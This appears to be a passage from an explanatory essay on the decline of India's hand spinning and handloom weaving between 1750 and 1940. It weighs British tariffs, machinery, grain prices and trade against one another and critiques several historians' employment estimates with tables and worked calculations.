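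Direct shipments to places where Britain did not set the import duties followed a similar pattern in the later years. Calcutta sent 13,633 bales of cloth to the United States in 1801 and 258 in 1829. Portugal took 9,714 bales in 1799 but fewer than 1,000 a year after 1825. Exports to the Arabian and Persian Gulfs held up until about 1820 and then fell too.

### How large was the loss?

The British home market took only a small share of India's cloth. Peak exports were a little under 5% of output by the figures given earlier. Even if all of those exports had gone to London, the 1788 re-export estimates imply that British customers would have kept between 15% of them, if they were all calico, and 60%, if they were all muslin. That is about 1 to 3% of the cloth India made, and Britain charged the full duty only on that part.

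*Onset of the industry's decline* finds that weaving had collapsed by 1824 in the three districts it covers, Burdwan, Birbhum and Hooghly, where it had grown on European orders. Ray estimates that Bengal's industry as a whole had shrunk by about 28% by the middle of the century. Both can be right if the districts that wove for export declined first. But much of the three districts' cloth had gone to buyers outside Britain, so the duties account for only part of their collapse.

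### Did protection help British industry learn?

The duties could have done more harm than these figures suggest if they gave Lancashire time to become competitive. Inikori and Parthasarathi argue that the Calico Acts did something like this by accident, because British makers could experiment in a protected home market while competition with Indian cloth in Africa and America pushed them to cut costs. Patrick O'Brien and two co-authors add that protection made the industry bigger, which made invention more likely. This is an argument for infant-industry protection, which temporarily shelters a new industry from imports while it develops.

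Pseudoerasmus, a pseudonymous economic history blogger, disagrees. The 1721 Act banned British all-cotton prints too, so it may even have delayed the invention of spinning machines, though Pseudoerasmus admits nobody has shown this. Home spinners and weavers used cheap equipment, and making more cloth this way did not lower the cost per yard. In addition, most British cotton went into velvets, ribbons, stockings and other goods that did not compete with India's.

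That last point rests on a rough calculation. In 1765 Britain collected excise on about 6.4 million yards of printed cloth. If 5 yards weighed a pound and half the fibre was linen, this cloth contained about 640,000 pounds of cotton, or 17% of the 3.8 million pounds that Britain imported. The true share was probably lower, because some of the cloth was silk or pure linen. And Arkwright and James Hargreaves, who invented the two most important early spinning machines, both had backing from stocking makers in Nottingham.

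Printing is the best example for the other side because it needed expensive equipment and a lot of practice. Yet the Dutch opened more than 90 printing shops in and around Amsterdam without such a ban.

The case for protection seems stronger in the 1780s, when British mills were starting to make muslin. Samuel Oldknow, one of the first English muslin makers, complained from London in 1786 that "Nobody will buy until the Indian Sale is over". That year, British manufacturers asked the government to encourage their "Infant Manufacture". An 18% duty could have kept some of these firms going until better machines brought their costs down. But they were catching up so quickly that the duty probably saved them a few years at most.

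### Would a self-governing India have taxed British cloth?

Later nationalists wanted tariffs to protect Indian industry. K. T. Telang, writing in the late nineteenth century, pointed to Britain's old bans and duties and said that an instrument "used as a sword against us" should now serve as a shield. *What Donald Trump has in Common with Colonial-Era Indian Thinkers* (Patel, 2025) describes how Indian opinion had been different while the damage to Indian weaving was being done. The *Bengal Herald*, whose owners included the reformer Rammohan Roy, called for "unrestricted commerce" and wanted Britain to drop its duties on Indian goods. Indians had no say over India's tariff at the time, so they may have asked only for what they thought they could get.

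Retaliation would probably not have saved the British market for Indian cloth. In 1813 Britain sold too little cotton cloth in India for a tariff threat to matter much. By 1830 the threat would have been serious, but Britain had already cut its duty to 10% and Indian cloth still wasn't selling there.

A tariff could have done far more in India, where weavers sold nearly all of their cloth. Costs in Bengal were 30 to 150% above England's in 1820, so British cloth would have needed a duty of about that size, less the cost of shipping, to sell for as much as Indian cloth. Indian families would have paid for it through higher clothing prices. The Company's 2½% duty made almost no difference to the price of British cloth.

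## Hand spinners and handloom weavers against machines

India's hand spinners and handloom weavers both competed with machines, under the same government and much the same low tariff. Nearly all the spinners lost their trade, but handlooms wove more cloth in 1940 than in 1820. Tariffs and political power therefore can't easily explain the difference. Proponents of the technology account explain it by which goods machines could make cheaply.

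### Hours per pound of yarn

A hand spinner made one thread at a time, in two stages. *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning 1835* describes the work in England. The spinner turned a wheel with one hand to spin a spindle, and with the other drew out a roll of combed cotton into a thick, loosely twisted thread called a roving. She then spun the roving into yarn. After each arm's length, she had to stop the wheel and wind up the new thread.

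James Hargreaves's jenny, from the mid-1760s, and Samuel Crompton's mule, from about 1779, repeated these motions on many spindles at once. Richard Arkwright's water-frame drew, twisted and wound the yarn without stopping. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) examines 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machines from 1780 to 1835 and concludes that the first switch from hand to machine raised productivity less than later improvements, which made the machines larger and faster and reduced the number of workers they needed. Hand spinners in India therefore competed with machine spinning, whose costs kept falling for decades.

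The mill's advantage over hand spinning was that one worker could tend a great many spindles. A single mill spindle was not much faster than a hand wheel. D. M. Amalsad, textile expert to the Madras government in the 1920s, noted that a modern spindle made at most 0.45 pounds of medium yarn in ten hours. A professional hand spinner could make about 0.25 pounds in that time if someone else prepared the cotton.

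Nagar collected 34 estimates of how much yarn Asian hand spinners, most of them Indian, could make. The average is 37 pounds a year, allowing a day of preparation for each day of spinning. The table gives this and related figures in hours, assuming that hand spinners worked 250 days of 8 hours and mill workers 300 days of 12 hours. A higher yarn count means a finer yarn, so 20s yarn is finer than 8s.

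| Method | Pounds per worker per year | Hours per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, coarse yarn (8s) | 74 | 27 |
| Hand wheel, medium yarn (20s) | 25 | 80 |
| Hand wheel, average | 37 | 54 |
| Indian mill, 1880 | 2,300 | 1.6 |
| Indian mill, 1900 | 4,300 | 0.8 |

Machines raised output per worker less in weaving than in spinning. In 1880 an Indian mill worker made about 63 times as much yarn as a hand spinner, but only about 34 times as much cloth as a handloom weaver. By 1900 the ratios were 116 for yarn and 47 for cloth. Nagar deliberately used low estimates of hand workers' output, so the true gaps were probably smaller. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, one early British power loom did the work of 10 to 20 hand weavers.

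The power loom was also fast only at plain work. Coloured or patterned cloth required frequent changes of the weft, the crosswise thread, and each change slowed the machine down. A handloom cost far less, so it mattered less if it stood idle.

### What the spinners lost

Weavers could use mill yarn in almost anything, which left hand spinners with few products of their own. They still made the very fine thread for the best Dhaka muslins and, in much larger amounts, coarse yarn from the short-fibred cotton of north India. Foreign mills used this cotton only as a last resort until the American Civil War of 1861–65 cut off their American supply. Textile firms abroad then adapted their machines to Indian cotton and kept buying it after the war. As a result, hand spinners had to pay more for cotton while the price of yarn was falling.

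*‘Deindustrialization’ Revisited* (Harnetty 1991) describes how weavers in two parts of central India used English yarn in the 1860s. In Nimar, it cost a quarter as much as local yarn. People thought it was weaker and dirtier, but weavers used it for everything except the finest cloth. In more remote Chanda, English yarn was only just arriving, and weavers used it only for second-class goods. By the 1920s, government tests found that mill yarn was stronger and more even than hand-spun yarn of the same count.

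Nagar estimates the number of hand spinners by dividing their yarn output by 37 pounds per spinner, which gives 4.5 million in 1860 and 2.9 million in 1880. Roy's output series shows no hand-spun yarn in 1900, so Nagar's figure of about 0.8 million for that year is a guess based on 1940. Between 1860 and 1900, India's total yarn output rose from 168 million to 573 million pounds, and by 1900 some 133,000 mill workers were making nearly all of it. The spinner estimates count full-time jobs, but most spinners worked part-time, so the number of women who lost income must have been higher.

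Hand spinners' pay fell before they gave up spinning. Nagar's figures imply that a woman who spun full-time earned 16 to 18% of a man's wage in 1820 and 1840, but only about 8% in 1860 and 1880. Some of the wage records for 1860 come from the inflated war years that followed, so the drop may have come slightly later. Yet there were more hand spinners in 1860 than in 1840. Mill yarn had lowered the most a buyer would pay (*v* in the bargaining formula), but women kept spinning because the least they would accept (*c*) was very low. Many families did not let women work outside the home, and spinning was one of the few ways to earn money inside it.

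The mills did not replace the work women lost in hand spinning. In most countries, women made up much of the workforce in cotton spinning mills, but Indian mills hired mostly men. Nagar thinks the decline of hand spinning probably weakened women's position within their families.

Nagar considers the loss minor for society as a whole because spinning paid so badly, but how badly it paid depends on the earnings figure used. Nagar estimates that an ordinary spinner earned roughly 5 rupees a year in the early nineteenth century. Wendt's figure for women's textile work in south India is four times as high, at about 20 rupees per household. The two figures cover different places and periods, and some households had several spinners. But even a small cash income matters a great deal to a widow who has no other income.

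### Indian yarn in China

Indian mills displaced Chinese hand spinners, as British and Indian mills had earlier displaced Indian ones. By 1900 India's net exports of mill yarn were about 240 million pounds a year, much more than its hand spinners had made in 1860. Nagar calculates that this was the work of about 6.5 million hand spinners, each making 37 pounds a year, compared with a loss of 3.7 million hand spinners in India.

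The calculation assumes that every pound of Indian yarn replaced a pound of hand-spun yarn. Nagar criticises Ray for a similar assumption about imported cloth in Bengal, because people also buy more when imports are cheap. The Chinese loss was therefore probably below 6.5 million, though it could have been larger than India's. India did not govern China, so hand spinners could lose their work to mills in a country that did not rule them. However, treaties with Western powers kept China's tariffs low.

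### Cloth that stayed with the handloom

*Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar, 2026) applies the same method to the years from 1800 to 1940. The next table gives its employment estimates and the handloom output they are based on.

| Year | Hand spinners, millions | Handloom weavers, millions | All weavers, with factories, millions | Handloom cloth, million square yards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
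| 1820 | 4.35 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 1,066 |
| 1840 | 3.84 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 1,027 |
| 1860 | 4.54 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 1,035 |
| 1880 | 2.89 | 1.68 | 1.69 | 677 |
| 1900 | about 0.8 | 2.84 | 2.87 | 1,144 |
| 1920 | about 0.8 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 1,284 |
| 1940 | 0.81 | 2.10 | 2.28 | 1,945 |

About 0.9 million handloom jobs disappeared between 1860 and 1880, when power looms took over the market for plain, medium-quality cloth. Handloom weavers kept the trade in cloth that power looms made badly or expensively. Factories could easily mass-produce the dhoti, the plain white cloth that men commonly wore wrapped around the waist and legs, but women's saris usually had coloured or patterned designs. Families also wanted special cloth for weddings and festivals. Handloom weavers also kept the market for very fine cloth and for very coarse cloth, which lasted longer when made by hand.

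These markets were valuable. In 1900 handlooms supplied about 30% of the yardage of cotton cloth that Indians bought, but about 58% of its value. The 58% figure uses prices from Nagar's economic model because official statistics rarely recorded handloom prices.

British manufacturers tried to enter these markets too. In 1866 J. Forbes Watson of the British government's India Office published 18 volumes of Indian cloth samples, with notes on their size, colour, place of origin and often price. The original plan was to distribute all 20 sets in Britain so that manufacturers could copy the cloth, but seven went to India. Britain never matched Indian dyeing and printing in general, according to Harnetty. It did learn to make one bright red cloth that competed with the red cloth of Umrer, a weaving town near Nagpur.

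Cheap yarn also helped the weavers who survived. Suppose a piece of cloth sells for 100, with 60 going to yarn and 40 to the weaver. If mill yarn cuts the yarn cost to 30, the weaver can sell the piece for 70 and still keep 40. Weavers of plain cloth gained little, because the factories they competed with used the same cheap yarn and could sell the cloth for less than 70.

To measure this squeeze, Nagar estimates what a handloom weaver could have earned from cloth identical to imported power-loom cloth. Measured in rice, those earnings fell considerably between 1840 and 1880. But 593 historical reports of what weavers actually earned show no decline on average between 1800 and 1940. Nagar concludes that weavers already made other kinds of cloth, switched to them, or left the trade.

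Those averages leave out people who stopped weaving. If the worst-paid weavers left first, the average could hold steady even though many families had become poorer. The steady earnings were also low. Unskilled weavers moved between weaving and farm labour, so farm wages, which barely rose, set what they could earn.

### Did weavers adapt or just survive?

Roy argues in *The Crafts and Capitalism* that skilled handmade cloth held its own on a large scale and that changes in the handloom industry helped create new forms of capitalism in India. In *Tools and Techniques*, Roy writes that by the end of the nineteenth century many weavers were investing in better looms, warping machines and Jacquards (devices that control complicated patterns). Work also shifted from part-time, low-value weaving to full-time, specialised weaving. *Communities of Skill in the Age of Capitalism* similarly describes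 weavers in the United Provinces of north India reinventing their skills when yarn prices rose in the early twentieth century.

Harnetty's evidence from the Central Provinces, a large region around Nagpur, is less encouraging. An official report for 1877–78 described hard times that had almost ended handloom weaving in a few places and elsewhere had forced the industry into "renewed activity even to the glutting of the markets with cheap goods". Weavers who earn less per piece may weave more pieces to feed their families, so rising output can be a sign of distress.

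The census hid some of this. It recorded 102,735 members of the Koshti weaving caste in the province in 1872 and 129,559 in 1881, and the census commissioner took figures like these to mean that weaving was not in decline. J. B. Fuller, an official there, explained that census takers treated a person's caste as their occupation, so growth in the caste was mistaken for growth in the trade.

Famine at the end of the century hit some weaving castes very hard. Between the censuses of 1891 and 1901, the general population of the Central Provinces fell by 8.3%. The Koris, a low-status weaving caste, declined by 20% and the Pankas by 15%, but the Koshtis by only 3.7%. These caste counts have the weakness Fuller pointed out, and some people may have moved away. But the figures suggest that the poorest weavers had little to fall back on.

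Sumit Guha estimates that the number of handloom weavers in the Central Provinces did not fall until the twentieth century. This is compatible with Harnetty's evidence, since weavers could become poorer without their number falling. Roy is persuasive about the weavers who had skills, credit and customers for specialised cloth, but not about everyone who kept weaving. Nagar also stresses the handloom's survival but calls it a symptom of poverty. The handloom could compete partly because weavers had few better-paid alternatives.

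### Bengal, Madras and Punjab

The national figures combine very different regional histories.

| Province | Handloom industry over time | Looms with a flying shuttle, 1942 report | Looms, as full-time equivalents, 1942 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | About 30 million pounds of yarn a year before 1861, then a steep fall until about 1890 and a later recovery | 67% | 125,000 |
| Madras | No fall in the number of looms, but slower growth than the population until 1900, then expansion | 81% | 308,000 |
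| Punjab | 31 million pounds of yarn in 1861, 49 million in 1880 and 65 million in 1940 | 5% | 257,000 |

Bengal's weavers had relied on coarse yarn that local women spun from north Indian cotton. Before 1860, most of Bengal's raw cotton exports went to China, which had no spinning mills, so hand spinners rarely had to compete with mills for cotton. Once mills elsewhere could use this cotton, its price rose, and weavers who had not yet switched to mill yarn suffered along with the spinners. Spinning mills opened around Calcutta from about 1880, and handloom weaving revived using their yarn.

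Madras came through the Civil War years much better, though the reason is less clear. Parthasarathi's case that it had lost looms before the 1820s rests partly on Vizagapatnam, where one part of the district had 10,710 looms before 1800 but the whole district had only 11,000 in 1819. Nagar replies that officials there missed most of the looms. Their count jumped from 7,287 in 1860 to 34,004 in 1870, which is too fast to be real growth. The early figures are therefore nearly useless as evidence for or against a decline.

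Hand spinning lasted longer in the Punjab than anywhere else, and it may have held weaving back. The flying shuttle lets a handloom weaver throw the weft across faster, but it put more strain on the yarn, and hand-spun yarn often broke. Punjabi weavers kept using the older, slower method, and they also kept a disproportionate number of looms.

Bihar, west of Bengal, probably did worst. Amiya Bagchi compared an early nineteenth-century survey with the 1901 census for a region along the middle Ganges. The share of people in hand spinning and weaving fell from 18.6% to 8.5%, according to Scroll.in. Nagar doubts the early survey but accepts that the decline was large. In south Bihar, the number of looms fell from about 42,900 around 1810 to 21,600 in the 1942 report.

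### The flying shuttle and the second fall

Handloom employment fell again after 1900, although handloom output was growing and, from the 1920s, tariffs on imported cloth were rising. Nagar attributes the fall to technical progress among the handloom weavers. The flying shuttle had been known in India since the late eighteenth century, but most weavers who adopted it did so after 1900. A government committee estimated in 1942 that the shuttle raised a loom's output from 4 to 7 square yards a day. With this and other improvements, annual output per handloom worker rose from about 400 square yards in 1900 to about 930 in 1940.

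Whether such a gain creates or destroys jobs depends on demand. Demand is inelastic if it grows by a smaller proportion than the price falls. Suppose each weaver makes 50% more cloth and competition passes the whole gain on to buyers, so the price drops by a third. If the elasticity of demand is 0.4, sales rise by about 18%:

(2/3)^(−0.4) ≈ 1.18

The number of weavers needed is sales divided by output per weaver:

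1.18 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.78

Employment falls by about 22%. It would have risen by about 22% with an elasticity of 1.5 and stayed the same with an elasticity of 1.

The example leaves out the cost of yarn, which a faster shuttle does not reduce. If yarn makes up half the price of cloth, the price falls by only a sixth. Sales then rise by about 8%, and employment falls by about 28%.

In either case a remaining weaver earns no more than before, because the weaver makes 50% more pieces but earns a third less for the labour in each. For example, after the local department of industries gave flying shuttles to one group of weavers in central India, the price of their cloth fell, and their caste resolved to burn the shuttles and go back to the old method. A weaver gained by being faster than the others, but once everyone had the new shuttle, the benefit went to the buyers.

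Some direct evidence suggests that demand was inelastic. Between 1900 and 1938 Indians bought handloom and power-loom cloth in nearly constant proportions, even when the relative price changed a lot. Nagar's estimate of how much buyers switched between the two as prices changed is not statistically different from zero. But Nagar had to construct the handloom price from yarn prices, wages and assumed output per weaver, and errors in that price could hide some switching. The 1942 committee believed that the two kinds of cloth did compete on price.

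The size of the second fall also depends heavily on the estimate of handloom output in 1900. Roy puts it at 646 million yards and Nagar at 1,144 million. Nagar uses data for 1901–02 instead, because plague had disrupted the Bombay mills in 1900, and assumes that each pound of yarn made more cloth. With Roy's output figures and Nagar's productivity figures, there would have been only 1.6 million handloom weavers in 1900. Their number would then have risen to 2.1 million by 1940, with no recovery before 1900 and no second fall after it.

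Nagar's correction for the plague year is reasonable, and a separate annual series shows employment falling, particularly after 1905. The census also shows fewer people in crafts in the early twentieth century, though historians disagree about how to interpret it. A second fall in employment is therefore likely, but Nagar's estimate of 0.74 million lost jobs is uncertain. Some of that estimated loss may reflect the shift to full-time weaving that Roy describes.

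Roy (2002), in *Acceptance of innovations in early twentieth century Indian weaving*, argues that weavers adopted new tools as part of a wider change in markets and in how they organised their work, not because they were losing to factories, and that some places and groups benefited much more than others. Roy gives a more favourable account than Nagar, but both reject the idea that handloom technology stood still.

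### Handloom weavers in Britain

British handloom weavers' pay fell much more steeply. In the English cotton industry, they earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, when factory workers earned about 120, according to Knowable Magazine. In two Lancashire towns, weaving families' earnings halved in the five years from 1814.

The power loom probably caused only part of this early fall, though it did make a recovery impossible. British mills still had few power looms in 1820, and many people had crowded into hand weaving while yarn was cheap and pay was good. The figures are also money wages, and prices fell after the wars with France ended in 1815, so living standards fell less than wages did.

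British weavers could survive a larger wage cut than Indian weavers. In 1800, Bangalore's weavers of coarse cloth earned 3 pence a day, or at most 18 pence in a six-day week. Even at 99 pence a week, British weavers earned more than five times as much in money, though food cost more in Britain. Indian weavers earning 18 pence a week could hardly feed themselves after a cut of more than half, so they had to find other work if the price of their cloth collapsed.

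Britain also lost more of these jobs to mechanisation than India did, relative to its population. Nagar cites estimates that Britain had about half a million hand spinners just before mechanisation and that a quarter of a million cotton handloom weavers later lost their work, in a population no more than a tenth of India's in 1860.

Many displaced British spinners were able to take up weaving, which was growing because yarn had become so cheap. When power looms spread, British handloom weavers had no similar trade to move into, and the new factories needed relatively few people. Most Indian spinners could not even move into weaving. Outside Assam, where women did much of the weaving, it was usually a full-time, specialised trade for men, and cheap yarn created few openings for the women who had lost their spinning work.

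## Estimates of how much each cause contributed

To work out how much each cause contributed to the decline, economists have to estimate what would have happened without that cause. The few who have tried this for India disagree even about when most of the decline took place.

### Dear grain, drought and the end of Mughal rule

In *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008) date most of India's industrial decline to about 1750–1860 and think it began with problems inside India. As the Mughal empire broke up, its successor states increasingly sold the right to collect taxes, and the share of the crop that cultivators had to hand over rose from at most 40% to 50% or more. Armies also took men and draught animals away from farms. When Ahmed Shah Durrani invaded from the north-west in 1759, the cost of hiring bullocks rose by 500% on a route nearly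 600 kilometres from the fighting.

Drought also contributed to the decline of Indian weaving. Williamson (2008), in *Globalization and the Great Divergence*, finds drought in 18% of the years from 1650 to 1774 and in 40% of those from 1785 to 1825. Smaller harvests raised grain prices, so textile workers living near subsistence needed higher money wages, which made Indian cloth less competitive.

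The two economists formalise this in a model with three sectors: textiles, grain, and farm exports such as opium, indigo and raw cotton. World markets set the prices of cloth and farm exports, while grain is sold only within India. Wages always buy the same amount of grain. Textile output is TL^γ, where L is the number of textile workers, T is the level of technology and γ is between 0 and 1. Competition drives profits to zero, so the value of the cloth equals the wage bill:

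pTL^γ = wL, and therefore L = (pT/w)^(1/(1−γ))

With technology unchanged, textile employment depends only on the own wage, which is the wage divided by the price of cloth (w/p). The own wage rises if higher grain prices push wages up or if British competition pushes cloth prices down, and either change reduces textile employment.

In Williamson's data, the own wage in textiles (the wage divided by the price of cloth) roughly tripled between 1765 and 1810 and tripled again by 1850. Williamson attributes the first increase mainly to expensive grain and the second mainly to cheaper British cloth. Better prices for farm exports also drew workers away from textiles. By 1810, the price of cloth relative to those exports was a fifth of its 1780 level.

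The evidence for the first period is thin. In their 2005 version, Clingingsmith and Williamson had no wage figure between 1750 and 1807, so they drew a straight line between those years. Their cloth prices up to 1820 are London prices for Indian muslin and calico. According to Williamson, cloth prices halved between 1785 and 1810. If prices had been level before 1785, this alone would have doubled the own wage, and wages would only have had to rise by half to triple it. British muslin was underselling Indian muslin in London by 1793, so British machines may account for much of the increase that Williamson attributes mainly to grain.

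The model also implies implausibly large job losses. The exponent 1/(1−γ) is always greater than 1, so a tripling of the own wage eliminates at least two-thirds of textile jobs. Losses on that scale had not happened by 1810. Bengal's weavers were still using almost 30 million pounds of yarn a year around 1800, and Williamson puts exports at only about 6–7% of India's textile market then. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

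Drought and war after 1760 fit the price data better than the fall of the Mughals. Grain prices nearly doubled between 1700 and 1760, as the empire broke up, despite unusually good weather. But money wages fell until 1740, and Williamson finds that Indian cloth if anything became more competitive before 1760. Estimates by Broadberry and colleagues show income per head falling steadily through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so that decline began while the empire was still strong.

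Nagar doubts that the Mughals had done much for farming, particularly in Bengal. Nagar also points out that Bengal's weavers used more yarn between about 1815 and 1860, when textiles should have been shrinking under this theory.

### Terms of trade

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. Williamson argues that if cheap British goods were India's main problem, its terms of trade should have improved enormously, because British factories made imports cheaper and bid up the price of raw materials. Between 1800 and 1870, terms of trade improved by 15% in India, 231% in Southeast Asia, 247% in Latin America and 270% in the Middle East.

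Yet foreign cloth took over the Indian market about as thoroughly as the Ottoman one. India was a net exporter of textiles in 1800, but by 1877 net imports supplied 58 to 65% of its market. Williamson concludes that domestic problems did more damage in India than elsewhere.

This comparison understates the shock to Indian weavers, because India exported cloth as well as importing it. Cotton cloth still made up 33% of its exports by value in 1811. If cloth is a third of exports and 55% of imports, and its price halves while other prices stay the same, export prices fall by about 17% and import prices by about 28%. The terms of trade then improve by only 15%, even though the weaver's cloth has lost half its value. This effect weakened as cloth's share of exports shrank, so it probably explains only part of the difference between India and the other regions.

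### British wages and the price of raw cotton

*Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700-1850* (Broadberry and Gupta, 2009) looks for the cause in Britain. In the early eighteenth century British wages were more than four times Indian wages, so British producers could not copy India's labour-intensive methods and had a strong reason to look for labour-saving machines. *Cotton Textiles and the Great Divergence*, also by Broadberry and Gupta, finds that British labour costs per unit of output eventually fell below India's despite the much higher wages.

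Britain's lower labour cost per piece was not enough on its own to make its cloth cheaper than India's, because Britain had to import its cotton. Suppose an Indian worker earns 10 a week and makes one piece of cloth, while a British worker earns 40 and makes five. Labour then costs 10 a piece in India and 8 in Britain. If the cotton in each piece costs 10 in India and 14 in Britain, Indian cloth is still cheaper, at 20 against 22. British cloth becomes cheaper once its cotton costs less than 12 a piece.

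This helps explain the timing. The advantage began to move to Britain in the late eighteenth century, but Broadberry and Gupta argue that rising cotton costs delayed the full shift until after the Napoleonic Wars. That fits the sudden reversal of the cloth trade after 1813. Their argument also lets the technology account explain why the machines appeared in Britain, where labour was expensive, and not in India. But a comparison of production costs can't show how many Indians lost their work, or how much longer they would have kept it if a tariff had protected them.

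### How much had Bengal and Bihar lost by 1860?

Indrajit Ray measured the decline in Bengal by how much cotton its producers used. According to Nagar, Ray's figures fall from 565,000 maunds in 1791 to between 408,000 and 491,000 in the late 1840s, a decline of 13 to 28%. Nagar argues that Ray counted imported yarn equivalent to only 18,000 maunds of cotton, when the true figure was probably about 90,000. Adding the missing 72,000 maunds to the late 1840s figures reduces the decline to between almost nothing and 15%.

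The correction matters more for weavers than for spinners. Imported yarn kept Bengal's weavers in work, but it replaced yarn that local women might have spun.

Ray also estimated that Bengal and its neighbouring districts lost about half a million jobs, assuming that every yard of imported cloth replaced a yard of local cloth. Nagar's upper estimate for Bengal alone is a decline of 62,500 weavers and about 100,000 spinners up to the 1830s. Neither estimate shows how much each cause contributed, and Ray's argument for blaming British technology over British duties is based on the timing of the decline.

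Amiya Bagchi's comparison of Francis Buchanan's 1809–13 survey of Bihar with the 1901 census shows a much larger decline. As Clingingsmith and Williamson rearrange the numbers, the share of people who depended on industry fell from 21.6% to 8.5%. Spinning and weaving fell from 12.6% to 1.3%, and all other industry only from 9.0% to 7.2%. Bagchi's own total for the early survey was 18.6%, which Clingingsmith and Williamson think is a mistake. Scroll.in gives that figure for spinning and weaving alone. A different assumption about how many people each spinner supported raises the early total to 28.5%.

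Marika Vicziany, another historian, objected that the sources could not reliably separate farm work from industry, that census officials had changed their definitions of occupations, and that many people did both kinds of work. According to Gadre's summary, Bagchi replied that he had regrouped the 1901 occupations to match the earlier survey, and that Buchanan had recorded a great deal about artisans' incomes and backgrounds. Bagchi added that the decline of industry had itself blurred the line between occupations, but this argument is weak because it assumes the decline he was using the figures to prove.

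Buchanan probably counted too many people. Nagar notes that Buchanan's figures for south Bihar imply almost as much cotton use as Nagar would expect for the whole of Bihar. Still, a large decline in spinning is hard to doubt, given what happened in the rest of India.

The date of Bihar's decline is much less certain, because the two surveys are ninety years apart. Clingingsmith and Williamson combine them with Daniel Thorner's work on the census, which found little change after 1881, and conclude that most of the nineteenth-century decline came before 1850. But a decline that was over by 1881 could have happened in the 1860s and 1870s. Thorner's finding for 1881 to 1901 also covers only men, and most spinners were women.

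Estimates for India as a whole also differ widely. Clingingsmith and Williamson cite unpublished figures by Amalendu Guha in which the yarn available to handlooms fell from 419 million pounds in 1850 to 221 million in 1900. Nagar's figures imply about 199 million pounds in 1860 and 220 million in 1900. The two estimates are almost the same for 1900, so whether handloom weaving collapsed or held steady depends on how much cloth India made in the middle of the century, and nobody counted production at that time.

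### Nagar's two imaginary Indias

Only Nagar estimates what percentage of the decline in handloom weaving came from trade and technology. Nagar's model has five products: raw cotton, yarn, handloom cloth, factory-type cloth, and a combined category for grain and everything else. Workers switch between making these products in response to wages and prices. Families divide their spending between cloth and other goods. The model assumes they buy the two kinds of cloth in fixed proportions, based on evidence that buyers rarely switched between them.

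Nagar fits the model to actual prices, wages and output for seven years between 1820 and 1940, then uses it to simulate two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, India has no foreign trade and people keep using hand tools. In the second, India still has no foreign trade but has modern spinning and weaving machines from 1880. The table gives the number of weavers in millions, including factory weavers. Its observed figures for the early years are slightly lower than the employment estimates given earlier because of how the model works.

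| Year | Observed | No trade, with machines from 1880 | No trade, no machines | Trade's share of the total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 2.52 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 100% |
| 1840 | 2.37 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 100% |
| 1860 | 2.36 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 100% |
| 1880 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 3.30 | 10% |
| 1900 | 2.87 | 3.23 | 4.66 | 20% |
| 1920 | 2.52 | 2.89 | 5.24 | 14% |
| 1940 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 6.48 | 6% |

Nagar compares India in 1900, which had 2.87 million handloom weaving jobs, with a hypothetical India whose growing population could buy only handmade cloth and would have had much less of it. The hypothetical India would have had 4.66 million of these jobs, a gap of 1.79 million. Machines without trade would have eliminated 1.43 million of them, leaving 3.23 million. Nagar attributes the remaining 0.36 million, or 20% of the gap, to trade. The gap is not a drop in the actual number of weavers, which was higher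 in 1900 than in 1820.

The model attributes the whole gap from 1820 to 1860 to trade because it assumes India had no machines before 1880. But the cloth India imported in 1860 was cheap because British factories had woven it on power looms. The effect of power looms is therefore counted as trade in 1860 but mostly as technology in 1880, and this change in assumptions is the main reason trade's share drops from 100% to 10%.

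Nagar admits that several modelling choices exaggerate the role of trade. The model treats British and Indian factory cloth as interchangeable, although the British cloth was usually made from better cotton. It also assumes that mills in an India closed to trade would have been as productive as the real ones, which had imported virtually all their machinery and, at first, many of their managers and skilled staff. Both choices make it easier for Indian producers to replace imports, so closing the country saves more jobs in the model.

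The second choice also favors technology as the explanation, because it assumes that a closed India would have had the machines. In 1880 India's mills wove about 124 million square yards, and net imports were 1,332 million. To replace those imports, the mills would have had to weave almost twelve times as much as they did. If a closed India had built its mills more slowly than assumed, more handloom weavers would have kept their work, and trade would account for a larger part of the gap.

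The model also assumes that families bought factory and handloom cloth in fixed proportions, so cheaper factory cloth leads them to buy more handloom cloth as well. If some families switched from handloom to factory cloth, the model leaves out handloom jobs lost to imports and to Indian mills.

### Removing trade first

The 20% also depends on the order in which the calculation adds machines and trade. Nagar starts with a closed India that has no machines, adds the machines, and then opens the country to trade. One could instead open it to trade first and add the machines afterwards, but this requires a fourth case that the model does not include, in which India is open to British cloth but has no mills.

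If India had opened to trade but had no weaving factories of its own, Lancashire would probably have supplied most of its factory cloth. Only about 29,000 of India's 2.87 million weavers worked in Indian factories in 1900, so weaving employment might have been much the same without those factories. If it had been 2.9 million, opening the country to trade would account for 4.66 − 2.9 = 1.76 million of the 1.79 million missing jobs, or 98%, and adding Indian machines would account for the other 2%.

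Averaging the two results would give trade a share of about 59%, but there is no historical reason to weight them equally. Either machine-made imports from Britain or the same machines installed in India could have eliminated most of these jobs on their own, so there is no correct way to split the losses between the two causes by percentage.

Nagar's figures are more useful for the narrower question of how many more weavers India would have had in 1900 if it had kept out foreign cloth but still adopted machines. The answer is about 0.36 million, or 12%. Keeping out foreign yarn would have made even less difference to the number of spinners. By 1900 India's own mills spun far more yarn than they sold in India, and in the model hand spinning collapses between 1860 and 1900 with or without trade.

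### What the studies leave out

| Study | Evidence | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clingingsmith and Williamson | Prices and wages, 1700–1850 | Expensive grain did most damage before 1810, cheap British cloth afterwards | Few wage figures and no estimate of jobs lost |
| Broadberry and Gupta | British and Indian wages, productivity and cotton costs | Britain gained the advantage from the late eighteenth century | Measures competitiveness, not Indian employment |
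| Ray | Cotton used in Bengal | A decline of 13–28% by the late 1840s, mainly because of machines | Probably misses much of the imported yarn |
| Bagchi | Bihar in 1809–13 and 1901 | Industry's share of the population fell by more than half | Shows neither the cause nor the date |
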